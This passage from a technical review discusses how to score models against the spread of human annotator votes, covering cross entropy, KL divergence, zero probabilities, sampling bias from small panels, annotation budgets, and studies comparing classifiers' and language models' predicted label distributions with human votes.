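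Reversing the KL divergence is less harmful, because KL(q‖p) is also zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so a perfect match still gets the best score. Singh and colleagues defend the usual direction with the same 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split, but they wrongly say that KL(q‖p) is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first label. That is true of the reversed cross entropy, whereas KL(q‖p) is 0.51 there and zero when the model matches the histogram.

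The two KL divergences differ in how they treat imperfect models. Suppose model C gives entailment 0.65, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0. KL(q‖p) is 0.11 for C and 0.23 for A, so C scores better than A. But KL(p‖q) is infinite for C, because one annotator chose contradiction. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, explains how the two measures affect a model that isn't flexible enough to match its target. Minimising KL(p‖q) typically makes the model cover all the likely labels, while minimising KL(q‖p) often makes it concentrate on one. KL(p‖q) is therefore the better choice for measuring whether a model gives probability to minority readings.

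### A zero on a chosen label

Model C's cross entropy is infinite too. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a model gives a label zero probability and even one annotator chooses it, the item's score is infinite, and so is the average over the test set. A label that nobody votes for has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the score, whatever probability the model gave it.

An infinite penalty has some logic, since the model gave a probability of zero to a label that an annotator then chose. But the vote may have been a mistake, in which case one wrong click has decided the result for thousands of items. The penalty for a very small probability is finite. If model C gave contradiction a probability of one in a million, that single vote in ten would add about 1.4 to the item's score.

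Researchers usually avoid infinities by replacing zeros with a small positive number, and the number they choose can change the results. Rizzi and colleagues, for instance, list a cross entropy of 2.76 for a model that gives no probability to a label with 10% of the votes. The formula gives infinity, but replacing the zero with one in a trillion gives 2.76.

Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, removed zeros from the human side instead. They converted annotators' labels into targets with the softmax function, which exponentiates numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross entropy in the usual direction can handle zeros in the target, but they also tested KL(q‖p), which is infinite if the model gives any probability to a label without votes. Softmax changes the vote shares, so a model that matched the target perfectly would not match the votes. Applied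 to the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258, a much more even split. Applied to the counts 6, 3 and 1, it gives 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, which is close to unanimous.

### Choices that change the reported number

Two papers can report different cross entropies for the same model and the same votes, so the number is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it was calculated. Three choices matter besides the direction and the treatment of zeros.

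The units of the score depend on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats and base 2 gives bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*). Model B's score of 0.90 nats is 1.30 bits, which would look worse than A's 1.21 nats to someone who didn't check the units. Changing the base never changes a ranking within one paper, but papers don't always state the base, and some mix notations. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) writes KL divergence with a plain "log" and entropy with a base-2 one. Kohli's entropy results are correlations, so the base doesn't affect them, but a reader who wanted to add the two quantities would have to find out which base the KL divergence uses.

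Researchers can also choose whether to average over items or over votes. The formula in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) is typical. It averages the cross entropy over items, so every item has equal weight. Averaging over votes gives more weight to items with more annotators. Suppose the bakery item, with ten votes, has a score of 1.21, and another item, with 100 votes, has a score of 0.20. The average over items is 0.71 and the average over votes is 0.29. The two methods agree when every item has the same number of votes, as in ChaosNLI. They will be close for Peterson and colleagues' photos, which have between 47 and 63 votes each. The difference could be large in a dataset with extra votes only for disputed items, because an average over votes would mostly reflect those items. Averaging over items is the safer default unless a researcher wants to predict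 individual votes.

Finally, a paper may subtract the entropy and report KL divergence, as Kohli does. If the items and the averaging are the same, this lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the gap between two models, which is 0.31 for A and B either way. Amos shows that cross entropy and KL(p‖q) also have the same gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, so training isn't affected either.

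The percentage improvement depends on the measure. Going from model A to model B reduces cross entropy by 25% but KL divergence by 98%, so a reader who doesn't know which measure a paper used could easily misjudge the size of an improvement.

Subtracting the entropy also affects comparisons between items. In another of Rizzi and colleagues' examples, a model that perfectly matches a 50–50 split has a cross entropy of 0.69, while a perfect match to a 90–10 split has 0.33. They count this as a flaw, since both predictions are perfect. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is zero in both cases. The raw score still helps show how predictable the votes are, but it mixes the difficulty of the items with the quality of the model. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about weather forecasts, where a forecaster may score better just because the weather is more predictable in their location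 or season.

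## What counts as a good score, and how many annotators does it take?

A cross entropy score means little without something to compare it with, because what counts as good depends on how much the annotators disagreed and how many labels they could choose from. A score of 0.76 could be close to perfect on one dataset and worse than guessing on another.

### Reference points

The lowest score a model can get is the average entropy of the annotation histograms. A crude reference for a poor score is a uniform guess, which gives each of K labels a probability of 1/K. Its score is log K however the annotators voted, which is 0.69 for two labels, 1.10 for three and 1.61 for five. (Scores here are in nats unless marked otherwise.) A model can score worse than this if it is confident and wrong often enough.

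A uniform guess is usually easy to beat because some labels are more common than others. A stricter baseline predicts the dataset's average label distribution for every item, still without using any item's content. Its score is the entropy of that distribution, which is at most log K and often far less.

Suppose a benchmark contains only the bakery item (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the soup item (1, 0, 0). The lowest possible score is 0.45. Predicting the average distribution (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) for both items scores 0.61. A model that scores 0.60 is 77% of the way from the uniform guess's score to the lowest possible score, but only 8% of the way there from the average distribution's score.

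Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) found a real case like this in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They reanalysed a classifier that estimated what share of people would call a news event "certainly accurate", a label that made up 79.7% of the votes. After they calibrated its predictions, the estimates ranged only from 77.6% to 83.1%. On these data, a 50–50 guess scores 1 bit, the average distribution scores about 0.73 bits, and the classifier scores 0.0023 bits lower than the average distribution. The classifier therefore looks 27% better than guessing, although it had learned almost nothing about individual events.

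None of these references shows how well people predict one another. To measure that, researchers can split each item's annotators into halves and use one half's vote shares to predict the other half's votes. This works with 100 votes per item. With few votes, the raw shares are very poor predictions, because any label that nobody in the small group chose gets a probability of zero. DICES-350 contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. Kohli compared its full histograms with the shares from small, randomly chosen groups of raters. The KL divergence averaged 2.23 with three raters, 1.12 with five, 0.32 with ten and 0.06 with twenty. The exact figures depend on what replaces the zeros. But with two labels, a 50–50 guess has a KL divergence of at most 0.69 (or 1 in bits), which is better than the average for five raters.

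Resnick and colleagues avoid the problem by learning from the rest of the dataset what a pattern of votes predicts. If the next vote was positive on 90% of the other items with two positive votes and one negative, their method predicts 0.9. They prove that, with enough items, no other way of combining anonymous votes gets a better expected cross entropy. They call the number of raters needed to match a classifier its rater equivalence. The news classifier has a rater equivalence of 0.48. Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.39 raters did. That figure rose to 11.41 when Resnick and colleagues used raw vote shares as the human panels' predictions instead, so a badly built human baseline can make a model look several times better than it is.

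### Six scores in need of a reference

*Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, by Xu, Theune and Braun, shows what happens without these references. They compared three ways of predicting the spread of votes on two datasets. In one dataset, five annotators labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or normal. In the other, at least three annotators rated each conversation on a five-step scale from not abusive to very strongly abusive. The first method fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the vote shares. The other two methods fine-tuned several sub-models on different sets of individual labels, let each one vote for a single label and counted the votes. One used BERT for its sub-models, and the other used Llama 2, a larger model.

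| | Hate speech (3 labels) | Abuse (5 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| One BERT model trained on vote shares | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Several BERT models voting | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Several Llama 2 models voting | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Uniform guess (natural logarithms) | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but most machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default. If the paper does too, the Llama 2 models scored worse on hate speech than a uniform guess would.

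Predicted probabilities of zero may be part of the reason. On hate speech, both voting methods did best with three sub-models, so their probabilities could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Whenever all three agreed, a single dissenting annotator made the true cross entropy infinite. Xu, Theune and Braun report finite scores without explaining how they handled this. If 3% of the votes went to labels with zero probability, replacing each zero with one in a trillion would add 0.83 to the score, while replacing it with one in a thousand would add 0.21. Zeros are unlikely to be the only reason, because larger groups of sub-models should produce fewer of them but scored worse on hate speech.

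Xu, Theune and Braun also conclude that their first method performs better on hate speech than on abuse, since 0.76 is lower than 0.98. Relative to the uniform guess, however, it does better on abuse, where 0.98 is 39% below 1.61, than on hate speech, where 0.76 is about 30% below 1.10. Neither comparison shows which dataset the method handles better, because some labels are much more common than others in both datasets, and the paper reports neither the average label distributions nor the entropy of the votes. If 85% of the abuse votes had gone to one label and the rest had split evenly, predicting those shares for every conversation would score 0.63, about as well as the best method.

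The paper gives no cross entropy for its majority-label baseline, even though that model also outputs probabilities. Kohli made this kind of comparison on NLI, scoring models trained on majority labels against the full histograms. A system that only picks a label can also be scored if its picks are converted to probabilities. Reddit's vote totals only favour one image or the other, so Resnick and colleagues gave the left image a probability of 57.8% if it had more net votes and 42.8% otherwise, based on how often people preferred it in each case.

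Xu, Theune and Braun instead ran a survey in which 36 people compared the baseline's probabilities with those of the BERT model trained on vote shares, for ten texts from each dataset. On hate speech, 55% of the answers favoured the model trained on vote shares, 33% favoured the baseline and 12% saw no difference. On abuse, the figures were 54%, 42% and 4%. The paper's significance test appears to compare each option's share with one third, which is a low bar, and on abuse the baseline also passed it (p = 0.0003). The 360 answers per dataset came from the same 36 people judging the same ten texts, so they carry much less information than 360 independent answers would.

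### What few votes do to the score

If n annotators drawn at random from the population vote on an item, the share of votes for label k, p̂_k, equals the population's share, p_k, on average. The model's cross entropy against the votes is −Σ p̂_k log q_k, where q_k is the model's probability for label k. Because q_k doesn't depend on who votes, the score is linear in the vote shares, and its average over possible panels of annotators is exactly H(p, q), the cross entropy against the population. This is true for any number of annotators, including one.

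Resnick and colleagues prove more generally that scoring a model against one randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of its average score across the population, while scoring it against a panel's majority vote can bias the estimate. For example, if 60% of people would label each item "positive", a classifier that always answers "positive" agrees with 60% of people on each item, but its agreement with the majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

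Entropy behaves differently because it is a curved function of the shares. To second order,

H(p̂) ≈ H(p) − Σ (1 + log p_k)(p̂_k − p_k) − ½ Σ (p̂_k − p_k)²/p_k.

The middle term averages zero. The average of (p̂_k − p_k)² is p_k(1 − p_k)/n, so the last term averages ½ Σ (1 − p_k)/n. The K shares add up to 1, which makes that sum (K − 1)/(2n). The entropy of the histogram is therefore too low, on average, by about

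(K − 1)/(2n).

KL divergence is cross entropy minus entropy, so if the entropy estimated from the votes is too low, KL divergence is too high by the same amount. With three labels, the error is about 0.20 for five votes, 0.10 for ten, 0.05 for twenty and 0.01 for a hundred.

The formula is an approximation. If the population splits 60–30–10 on the bakery item, the true entropy is 0.90 and the average entropy over all possible panels of five is 0.67, so the exact error is 0.23. The error is zero on an item where everyone agrees, so a benchmark of mostly easy items will have a smaller average error than the formula gives.

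A model that predicted the population's shares perfectly could thus have an average KL divergence of around 0.2 on a test with five votes per contested item, and 0.01 on one with a hundred. This makes it unsafe to compare KL divergences between datasets with different numbers of votes. The lowest possible score is also misleading with few votes, because it depends partly on which annotators happened to be on the panel, which no model could predict.

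When comparing two models scored against the same votes, the error cancels because both KL divergences subtract the same entropy. Kohli's results fit this well. Scored against 100 votes per item, the models trained on vote shares had a KL divergence of 0.136, compared with 0.175 for the best alternative. In a second experiment, Kohli trained on 80 votes and scored against the other 20, and the divergences were 0.171 and 0.212. Both rose by about 0.036, near the 0.04 that the formula predicts. The gap between them went from 0.039 to 0.041.

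An unbiased score can be very noisy. On the bakery item, model B (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) matches the population almost perfectly, and model A (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) is overconfident. But A gets the better score whenever at least four of five annotators choose entailment, which happens 34% of the time. Averaging over items quickly reduces this noise. Across 100 items like this one, the expected gap would still be 0.31, with a standard error of 0.04.

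### How many votes does a model need to learn from?

The number of votes needed to train a model is a separate question from the number needed to test one. In a May 2026 study, Kohli varied only the training votes, using the 3,113 NLI items in ChaosNLI, which have 100 votes each. Of these items, 2,179 were for training and 467 for testing. Kohli randomly picked between 3 and 100 votes for each training item, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on the resulting label shares, and always tested it against all 100 votes.

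Kohli used two measures, KL divergence and entropy correlation. Entropy correlation is the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes, so it shows whether the model's predictions are less certain on items that divide people. The percentages below are shares of the improvement gained by training on all 100 votes instead of majority labels.

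| Training votes per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL divergence has nearly stabilized by about 10 votes, while entropy correlation takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the most popular label's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. Even without a model, the entropy of three votes has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty. A test set with three votes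 per item is therefore a poor guide to which items people disagree on, whatever the model.

Kohli expects the general pattern to carry over to other tasks, but not the exact numbers. On DICES-990, a larger set of conversations with safety ratings, three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Adding a third of a vote to every label before computing the training shares removes the zeros and makes a small number of votes more useful. With ten votes per NLI item, this cut KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, nearly the same as with all 100 votes.

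Ten votes would be a much worse choice for a test set if the aim is to report KL divergence itself. Sampling error alone would add about 0.10, which is most of the 0.144 that the model trained on ten votes scored.

Kohli's study also provides label smoothing as a useful reference point, which needs no extra votes. Label smoothing takes a fixed share α of the probability from the gold label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With α = 0.3 and three labels, every training target gives 0.8 to the gold label and 0.1 to each of the others. The model learns to be less confident on every item, but gets no information about which items are contested.

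In the main comparison, which used a separate set of runs, KL divergence was 0.226 with majority-label training, 0.175 with the best level of smoothing and 0.136 with training on all the votes. Smoothing therefore achieved 57% of the improvement that came from training on all the votes, without needing any extra votes. It did not improve entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at all five levels of smoothing, about the same as with majority labels (0.49). Training on all the votes raised it to 0.64.

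Dividing the test items into thirds by the entropy of their votes shows why:

| Training target | KL, least contested third | KL, middle third | KL, most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| All 100 votes | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beat the real votes on the most contested items, where nearly even probabilities are a good guess, but it more than doubled the KL divergence on the clearest items. A model can thus lower its cross entropy just by being less confident overall, so a paper that reports an improvement over majority-label training should also include a smoothed baseline.

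### More items or more votes per item?

A team with money for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 items or ten votes on each of 100. If the aim is to find out which of two models has the lower cross entropy, simple arithmetic favours more items. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true gap between the models from item to item, and σ_w² the variance of the measured gap from vote to vote within an item. With N items and n independent votes on each, the average gap has a variance of

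(σ_b² + σ_w²/n)/N = (n σ_b² + σ_w²)/(Nn).

The budget fixes the total number of votes, Nn, so the variance grows with the number of votes per item, n, and one vote per item is best. For models A and B on the bakery item, σ_w is about 1. If σ_b were 0.3, a budget of 1,000 votes would give a standard error of 0.033 with 1,000 items, 0.044 with 100 items and 0.10 with ten.

Research on other measures has reached the same conclusion. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers is to spend the labeling budget on more items with one label each, even though the labels are noisy. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

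But a series of simulations has pointed the other way. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated votes based on real datasets, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes. For accuracy, one or two votes per item worked best on the three datasets about toxic, unsafe or offensive content. For KL divergence on the same datasets, the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models was 1,000 votes, with 100 to 300 on each item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) turned this into general advice to use more items to measure agreement with the majority, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

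The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the simulated models don't output probabilities. Each model gives as many randomly drawn answers per item as there are human votes, and the KL divergence compares the histogram of its answers with the histogram of the votes. With one answer each, both histograms have all their weight on a single label, so the divergence is either zero or a very large number that stands in for infinity. On one dataset of tweets about jobs, the measured gap between the same two kinds of model was 2.86 with one answer per item and 0.11 with 80, for the same total budget. Collecting more answers mostly fixes this problem. Pandita, Korn and colleagues list the simulator's lack of models that output probabilities as a limitation.

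For a model that outputs probabilities, the advice to buy more votes per item doesn't apply to comparing cross entropies. It still holds for estimating the entropy of the votes, reporting KL divergence or finding out which items divide people, because adding items doesn't correct the error from small panels. More votes are also the only way to reduce the noise when new items are too expensive or the test set already exists.

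### Intervals that cover both items and annotators

The calculation above assumes the votes are independent. In practice the same person labels many items, and someone who is quick to call things offensive does so throughout. If five people supply all 1,000 votes, having them label more items will not average out their habits.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They bootstrapped real ratings, meaning they repeatedly drew new samples from them, in two ways. The first method drew raters separately for each item, as if nobody had labelled more than one, and the second drew each rater along with all of that rater's labels. On DICES-350, separating a good simulated model from a copy with 20% of its answers scrambled took 10,000 votes by KL divergence under the first method and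 25,000 under the second. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together raised the requirement from 500 votes to 2,500 in a test with 30% of the answers scrambled. These models also gave sampled answers, so the exact vote counts may not apply to models that output probabilities, but shared raters make votes less independent in either case.

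A confidence interval for the difference in cross entropy between two models should come from resampling both items and annotators. Each repetition draws items and annotators with replacement, then recomputes the difference from the resulting votes. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. This works better for the difference between models than for a single model's KL divergence, because resampling the votes further lowers their entropy and pushes every KL divergence up.

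Resampling annotators requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and many public datasets don't include that information. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item but provides only the total for each label, so researchers can resample its items and the votes within each item, but not its annotators.

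## How closely do models match the spread of human labels?

Classifiers trained on gold labels match the spread of votes badly, sometimes worse than a uniform guess. Large language models, which can label items without special training, tend to disagree with one another on the items that divide people, but their probabilities are often far from the vote shares.

### Classifiers trained on gold labels

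Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether BERT's probabilities already reflected the disagreement they had found in their slider ratings. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each of the five NLI datasets, using the datasets' single labels. To compare its output with the ratings, they divided the slider into equal thirds for contradiction, neutral and entailment (one dataset has only two labels). They scored BERT only on the 289 of about 500 pairs where its top label matched both the dataset's label and the raters' majority. This made the test easier because it removed all of BERT's wrong answers.

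They also drew votes at random from BERT's own probabilities, to see how much mismatch chance alone would cause. They report a cross entropy of 0.03 for these simulated votes and 0.37 for the human ones, so sampling noise explains little of the mismatch. BERT's confidence depended more on the dataset than on the item. On RTE2, whose pairs come mostly from news text, it nearly always split its probability between labels, while on SNLI it usually put most of it on one label.

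The 0.03 is probably not a full cross entropy. When votes are sampled from a model's own probabilities, its cross entropy on average equals the entropy of those probabilities. To average 0.03, BERT would need to give one label about 99.5% probability for a typical pair, which doesn't match its behaviour on RTE2. A KL divergence would fit better, since sampling error alone adds about 0.026 with three labels and 39 votes.

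One of the paper's examples also suggests that the figures are too low for a full cross entropy. For one SNLI pair, the paper reports a cross entropy of 0.43 and a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the human votes. Each pair had at most 50 votes, so a cross entropy of 0.43 nats would make that probability at least e^(−50 × 0.43), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This inference relies on the published numbers, and the code behind them could contradict it. If it is right, the 0.37 leaves out the entropy of the votes, and BERT's full cross entropy was higher.

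Nie and colleagues scored nine classifiers, all trained on gold labels, against the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI. For comparison, 100 new people labelled each of 200 items from each set.

| KL divergence from the votes | SNLI items | MNLI items | αNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Lowest of the nine classifiers | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
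| New group of 100 people | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With three labels, two groups of 100 people from the same population would differ by about 0.02 by chance alone, so the new group predicted the original votes almost as well as possible. On MNLI and αNLI, all nine classifiers did worse than a uniform guess. The MNLI result is partly due to the contested items, which favour even probabilities, but this explanation doesn't apply to the αNLI items.

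More accurate models didn't always match the spread of human labels more closely. RoBERTa-large was the most accurate classifier on the SNLI and MNLI items. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was the least accurate on both but had the lowest KL divergence, probably because a weaker model is less confident and so is penalized less when people disagree with its top label.

Adding the entropy of the votes converts these KL divergences to cross entropy. A uniform guess has a KL divergence of log 3 minus that entropy, so these figures imply an average entropy of 0.55 nats for the SNLI votes. (Nie and colleagues' figure of 0.80 for the same items must be in bits.) The best classifier's cross entropy on SNLI is therefore about 1.02 nats, barely better than the uniform guess's 1.10.

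### Getting a distribution from a language model

A classifier outputs one probability per label, but a language model generates text, so researchers have to decide how to turn its output into a distribution. The same model can get very different scores depending on the method.

The most direct way to get a model's spread over the labels is to take the probability it gives each label word as its next word, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. But they aren't available for most leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reasoning determines the answer, so probabilities computed without it may not show how often the model would give each answer.

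Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also concentrate the model's probabilities on one answer when several are reasonable. The comparisons below don't isolate this effect because none includes the same model before and after tuning.

Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. A small sample often misses rare labels. A label with a 5% probability is missing from ten answers 60% of the time, and the cross entropy is then infinite if even one annotator chose that label.

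The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If the answer is a single word with no reasoning before it, a label with probability q at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to q^(1/T) at temperature T. Suppose a model's probabilities for the bakery item at temperature 1 are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, like model A's:

| Temperature | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Cross entropy |
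|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

At temperature 0, the model always answers entailment and the score is infinite. Raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence on every item, much like label smoothing.

Researchers can also get a whole distribution in one answer by asking the model for percentages, but the wording affects what those percentages mean. "How likely is each label?" asks for the model's own view, while "What share of annotators would choose each label?" asks for a prediction of the votes. A model could reasonably answer the first question with 100% for one label even if a tenth of annotators misread the sentence.

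In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models for the share of annotators. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked for the probability of each category.

Finally, researchers can have the model play different annotators and count the answers. This only works if the descriptions of the annotators change the answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models profiles of individual experts, including their writing and PhD dissertations, but the labels varied relatively little. Labels varied far more between models from different providers, so the main study used six such models. Pooling models adds variety, but the models are not a random sample of people, and they may share mistakes.

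In 120 matched set-ups, Ni and colleagues compared asking models for percentages with sampling their answers repeatedly. The percentages were closer to the human votes 93% of the time on randomly chosen items and 98% of the time on contested ones. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicts that 60% of annotators will choose a label should therefore give that label all ten times, which would wrongly suggest that all annotators agree.

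### Do models disagree on the same items as people?

The best evidence that models closely match the spread of human labels comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, with one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text is about taxes. They each labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts using the same written instructions.

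In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For all models but the oldest, agreement with the coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the coders averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 when all the models agree, about 0.25 when two of the 13 disagree with the rest, and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three humans agreed and 0.250 where they split. In the less reliable studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

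The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of total disagreement. In the more reliable studies, two human coders gave different answers on about 13% of texts, and two randomly chosen models did so on about 12%. In the less reliable studies, the figures were about 25% for humans and 15% for models. The models therefore disagreed too little on the tasks where people disagreed more. The study can't show how well the models' shares match the population's on individual texts, because three votes are too few to estimate those shares well.

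*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), which also used three annotators per question, similarly reports that models were less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less.

Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement between different models, but a single model's uncertainty is a weaker guide to which items divide people. Ni and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, where both the votes and the model's percentages have a variance of p(1 − p). They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and three kinds of emotion. When the models gave percentages without seeing examples, the average correlation between the two variances was between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the dataset and the type of reasoning.

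Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 between the entropy of four models' answers and the entropy of human votes on 28 emotion labels.

Part of the reason is that Inoshita and colleagues' texts had only three to five annotators each, too few to estimate entropy reliably. But noisy votes don't fully explain it. In Ni and colleagues' tests on negative emotions, DeBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on human vote shares, reached a correlation of 0.53, while the language models averaged about 0.33 against the same votes.

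A reasoning model can also write longer reasoning for items people disagree on without varying its answers much. Kamath and colleagues had 25 to 30 people rate how likely each of 210 conclusions was, such as that crops perished after a drought. Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning when people's ratings of a conclusion were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50. But when it gave 30 ratings for each conclusion, they always varied less than people's.

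### How far are the probabilities from the vote shares?

A model can be less certain on contested items and still predict far too little disagreement. For example, it might give its top label a probability of 99% on clear items and 95% on contested ones, where people split 60–40.

Recent studies rarely report cross entropy. Several instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the model's distribution and the human one with their average. It is zero for a perfect match and stays finite when one distribution gives a label zero probability.

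In November 2026, Wang and Li compared three models' percentages with human votes on two datasets. In BABE, five people labelled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed. The hate speech dataset contains 2,235 comments, each with at least two votes. Wang and Li turned off the models' extra reasoning. They also calculated the divergence with all the probability on each model's top label.

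| Jensen–Shannon divergence | News, percentages | News, top label only | Hate speech, percentages | Hate speech, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The percentages matched the votes better than the top label alone in all six cases. Some of this improvement could come simply from lower confidence, as with label smoothing. But the percentages also contained some information about individual sentences, because when a model gave a higher probability to "factual" or "opinion", more annotators usually chose that label. There was no such trend for "mixed".

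Sampling error also accounts for some of the remaining mismatch, about 0.05 nats on contested items with three labels and five votes.

Inoshita and colleagues found larger mismatches on a harder task, classifying emotions with 28 labels. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments, they collected 40 answers from each model, ten at each of four temperatures. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same dataset scored 0.30. The comments came from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa had probably seen some of them in training, which would make its score look better than it should.

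The four models often chose a different label from the annotators, and too little variation in their answers was not the main problem. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the divergence by only 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 0.09 for Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive model. Even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four chose "disapproval" much more often than people did. A poor score against the votes can therefore come from a wrong top label as well as from misplaced confidence.

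From each dataset, Ni and colleagues selected 200 items on which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. They measured the average gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" votes. The figures below are averages over five model sizes, using percentages and no examples in the prompt.

| Average gap on contested items | Chatbot helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
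|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary models, prompted to reason | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

All of these averages are worse than a constant guess of 50%, which can never be off by more than 0.17 because the actual shares lie between one third and two thirds. The constant guess has an unfair advantage, since it relies on knowing that the items are contested, which the models had to infer. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that the models often predicted a clear majority where there was none, or put the majority on the wrong side.

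The table also suggests that reasoning can help or hurt, depending on how the model learned to do it. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, whose training centres on problems with answers a program can check, such as mathematics. On contested items, they beat ordinary models in only 18% of matched comparisons. Prompting the ordinary models to reason improved their predictions 70% of the time.

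Ni and colleagues read 40 cases to find out why. In 85% of them, the reasoning models wrote mostly about the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models wrote about people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer could explain this, though 40 cases are not enough to establish the cause. Longer reasoning rarely helped.

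Kamath and colleagues, whose eight models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that a higher reasoning setting never significantly changed a model's median rating on a sample of 30 items. Persona prompts had limited effects on the spread of ratings. Raising the temperature didn't bring the spread up to the human level either, and some models began to produce endless random text as the temperature rose.

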